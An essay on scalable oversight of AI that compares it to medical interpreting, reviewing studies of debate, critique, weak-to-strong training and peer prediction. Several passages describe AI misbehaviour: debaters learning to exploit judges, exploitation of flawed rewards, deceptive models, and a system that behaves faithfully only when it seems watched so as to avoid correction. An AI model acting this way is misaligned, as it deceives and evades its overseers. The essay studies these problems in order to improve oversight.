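People seem to learn something from debates between AI systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, a setup researchers call consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

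The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy isn't high. Guessing would give 50%, and the published percentages imply that about 92 people judged the main debates, too few to show that their final accuracy beat guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

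*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes anyone who has to accept or reject one model's answer as being in a consultancy. A doctor who asks her AI interpreter whether it translated her correctly is in this position. The paper also notes that judges in earlier experiments did worse in consultancies than in debates when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

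*M-MAD* (2024) and *DITING* (2025) used debate between models to grade translations. But those models could read both the original and the translation, so the results are little evidence of how well debate would work for a judge who knows only one of the languages. She needs the debate to produce something she can check. If two systems disagree about whether the Vietnamese means "day" or "week", they could point to a dictionary entry or ask the patient to choose between two pictures of a pill calendar. The Klingon debaters have no dictionary or patient to consult, so their dispute about *qapla* doesn't end.

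A single critique may be nearly as good as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems, another criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, critics raised a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by about 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy under the main instructions. They made no clear difference in the other two. Removing the later rounds of argument changed little.

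In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five combinations. With an English-speaking doctor as judge, an AI critic that knows Vietnamese would easily meet the first condition. The second would require the critic to suggest a check that the doctor can carry out, such as asking the patient what would make her stop taking the pills.

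Training on debates also risks teaching the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which this happened, although the training also improved mathematical reasoning. They also cite work in which debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with training on ordinary AI feedback. Neither result necessarily applies to a judge who can't read half the evidence.

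### Training on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the judgements of a less capable supervisor. Researchers hope the model will learn the task the supervisor was attempting without copying the supervisor's mistakes. An interpreter that already knows Vietnamese might learn from an English speaker's ratings that she wants accuracy, then translate accurately even where she can't tell whether it has.

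This depends on what kind of mistakes she makes. If she mislabels 20% of renderings at random, the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. But if she approves every fluent rendering that lacks a warning, more examples only teach the model that warnings don't matter. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly shows mathematically that when both the original training data and the weak labels are biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor's confidence should match her accuracy, and that training should stop before the model learns her errors too closely. The museum visitors who stayed just as confident when they followed misleading translations would fail the first requirement.

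Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that some weak labels harm the stronger model. They trained a classifier to identify questions that the model could answer by itself, used the model's answers for those, and kept the weak labels for the rest. This beat the competing methods on three benchmarks. For an interpreter, developers could rely on the overseer for numbers and names and on the model for word meanings. But they would need bilingual people to judge at least some renderings to learn when to trust the model's answers.

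### Scoring interpreters against each other

Peer prediction seems better suited to translation because it doesn't need a judge who knows the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economics. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is, then estimates again after seeing another model's answer. The model that supplied the second answer earns

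score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose three AI interpreters separately translate the same Vietnamese instruction into English, and the first writes "twice a day". The expert, which needs to know only English, initially gives that wording a 20% chance. Seeing that the second interpreter also wrote "twice a day" raises the estimate to 80%, so the second scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If seeing the third's "twice a week" would lower the estimate from 20% to 5%, the third scores −1.39. An interpreter that leaves out the dose barely changes the estimate, so it scores about zero.

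Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium when all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. No model can increase its expected reward by departing from honesty while the others stay honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward. When the models' beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately if there are enough varied participants and experts. In an experiment, peer prediction with an expert of only 135 million parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when earlier training made it deceptive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

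The experiments used questions from 85 subject areas, so the method still needs to be tested on interpreting. The main danger is that the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. If two interpreters take *intoxicado* to mean drunk and a third knows the Cuban sense, the third loses points for the correct translation. The method would need interpreters with genuinely different training, and bilingual reviewers would have to check some of their output to find the mistakes they share.

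### How far the analogy goes

Interpreting research provides decades of evidence about people who depend on work they can't check, which most scalable oversight experiments lack. Clinicians rated untrained interpreters about the same as professionals, although the untrained ones made far more errors. The same problem is likely in other fields if AI systems are trained on user approval. The interpreting profession's transparency rule may also be useful elsewhere. For example, an AI research assistant could mark every place where it departed from its instructions, so that an expert with limited time knows where to look.

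The two people who rely on an interpreter can work together to test whether a message got through, because each understands one side of the conversation. For example, a doctor can watch a patient sort pills into a box and see whether the patient got the right instruction. A person who reviews an AI system's proof or research plan usually has no such partner.

The patient could understand the doctor's message if it were translated accurately. Even a truthful explanation of some advanced AI research might be too long or difficult for anyone to follow. Success with Vietnamese translation would therefore show that a method can work when raters lack a skill, but not that it works when the task exceeds human ability.

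When no expert exists, nobody can run the final step of the held-back experiment. Researchers could make the Vietnamese test more like that case by removing the overseers' dictionary, then the paired texts in the model's training data, then the patient's ability to show what she understood. If a method worked only with the dictionary, we would learn little from it about Klingon.

The analogy is weakest for an AI system with aims of its own. An interpreter that has learned to smooth over conflict will probably do it in audited conversations too, so bilingual reviewers can find examples in a random sample. A system trying to avoid correction might translate faithfully whenever a bilingual person seems to be listening. Researchers can test their methods on interpreters trained to deceive, but those interpreters will mostly use the kinds of deception the researchers thought of.

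Human interpreters also sometimes have their own aims, such as keeping the doctor on schedule. Courts deal with divided loyalties partly by letting each side bring its own interpreter, who has a reason to expose the other interpreter's mistakes. Two copies of the same AI model may have no such reason, even if one works for the doctor and the other for the patient.
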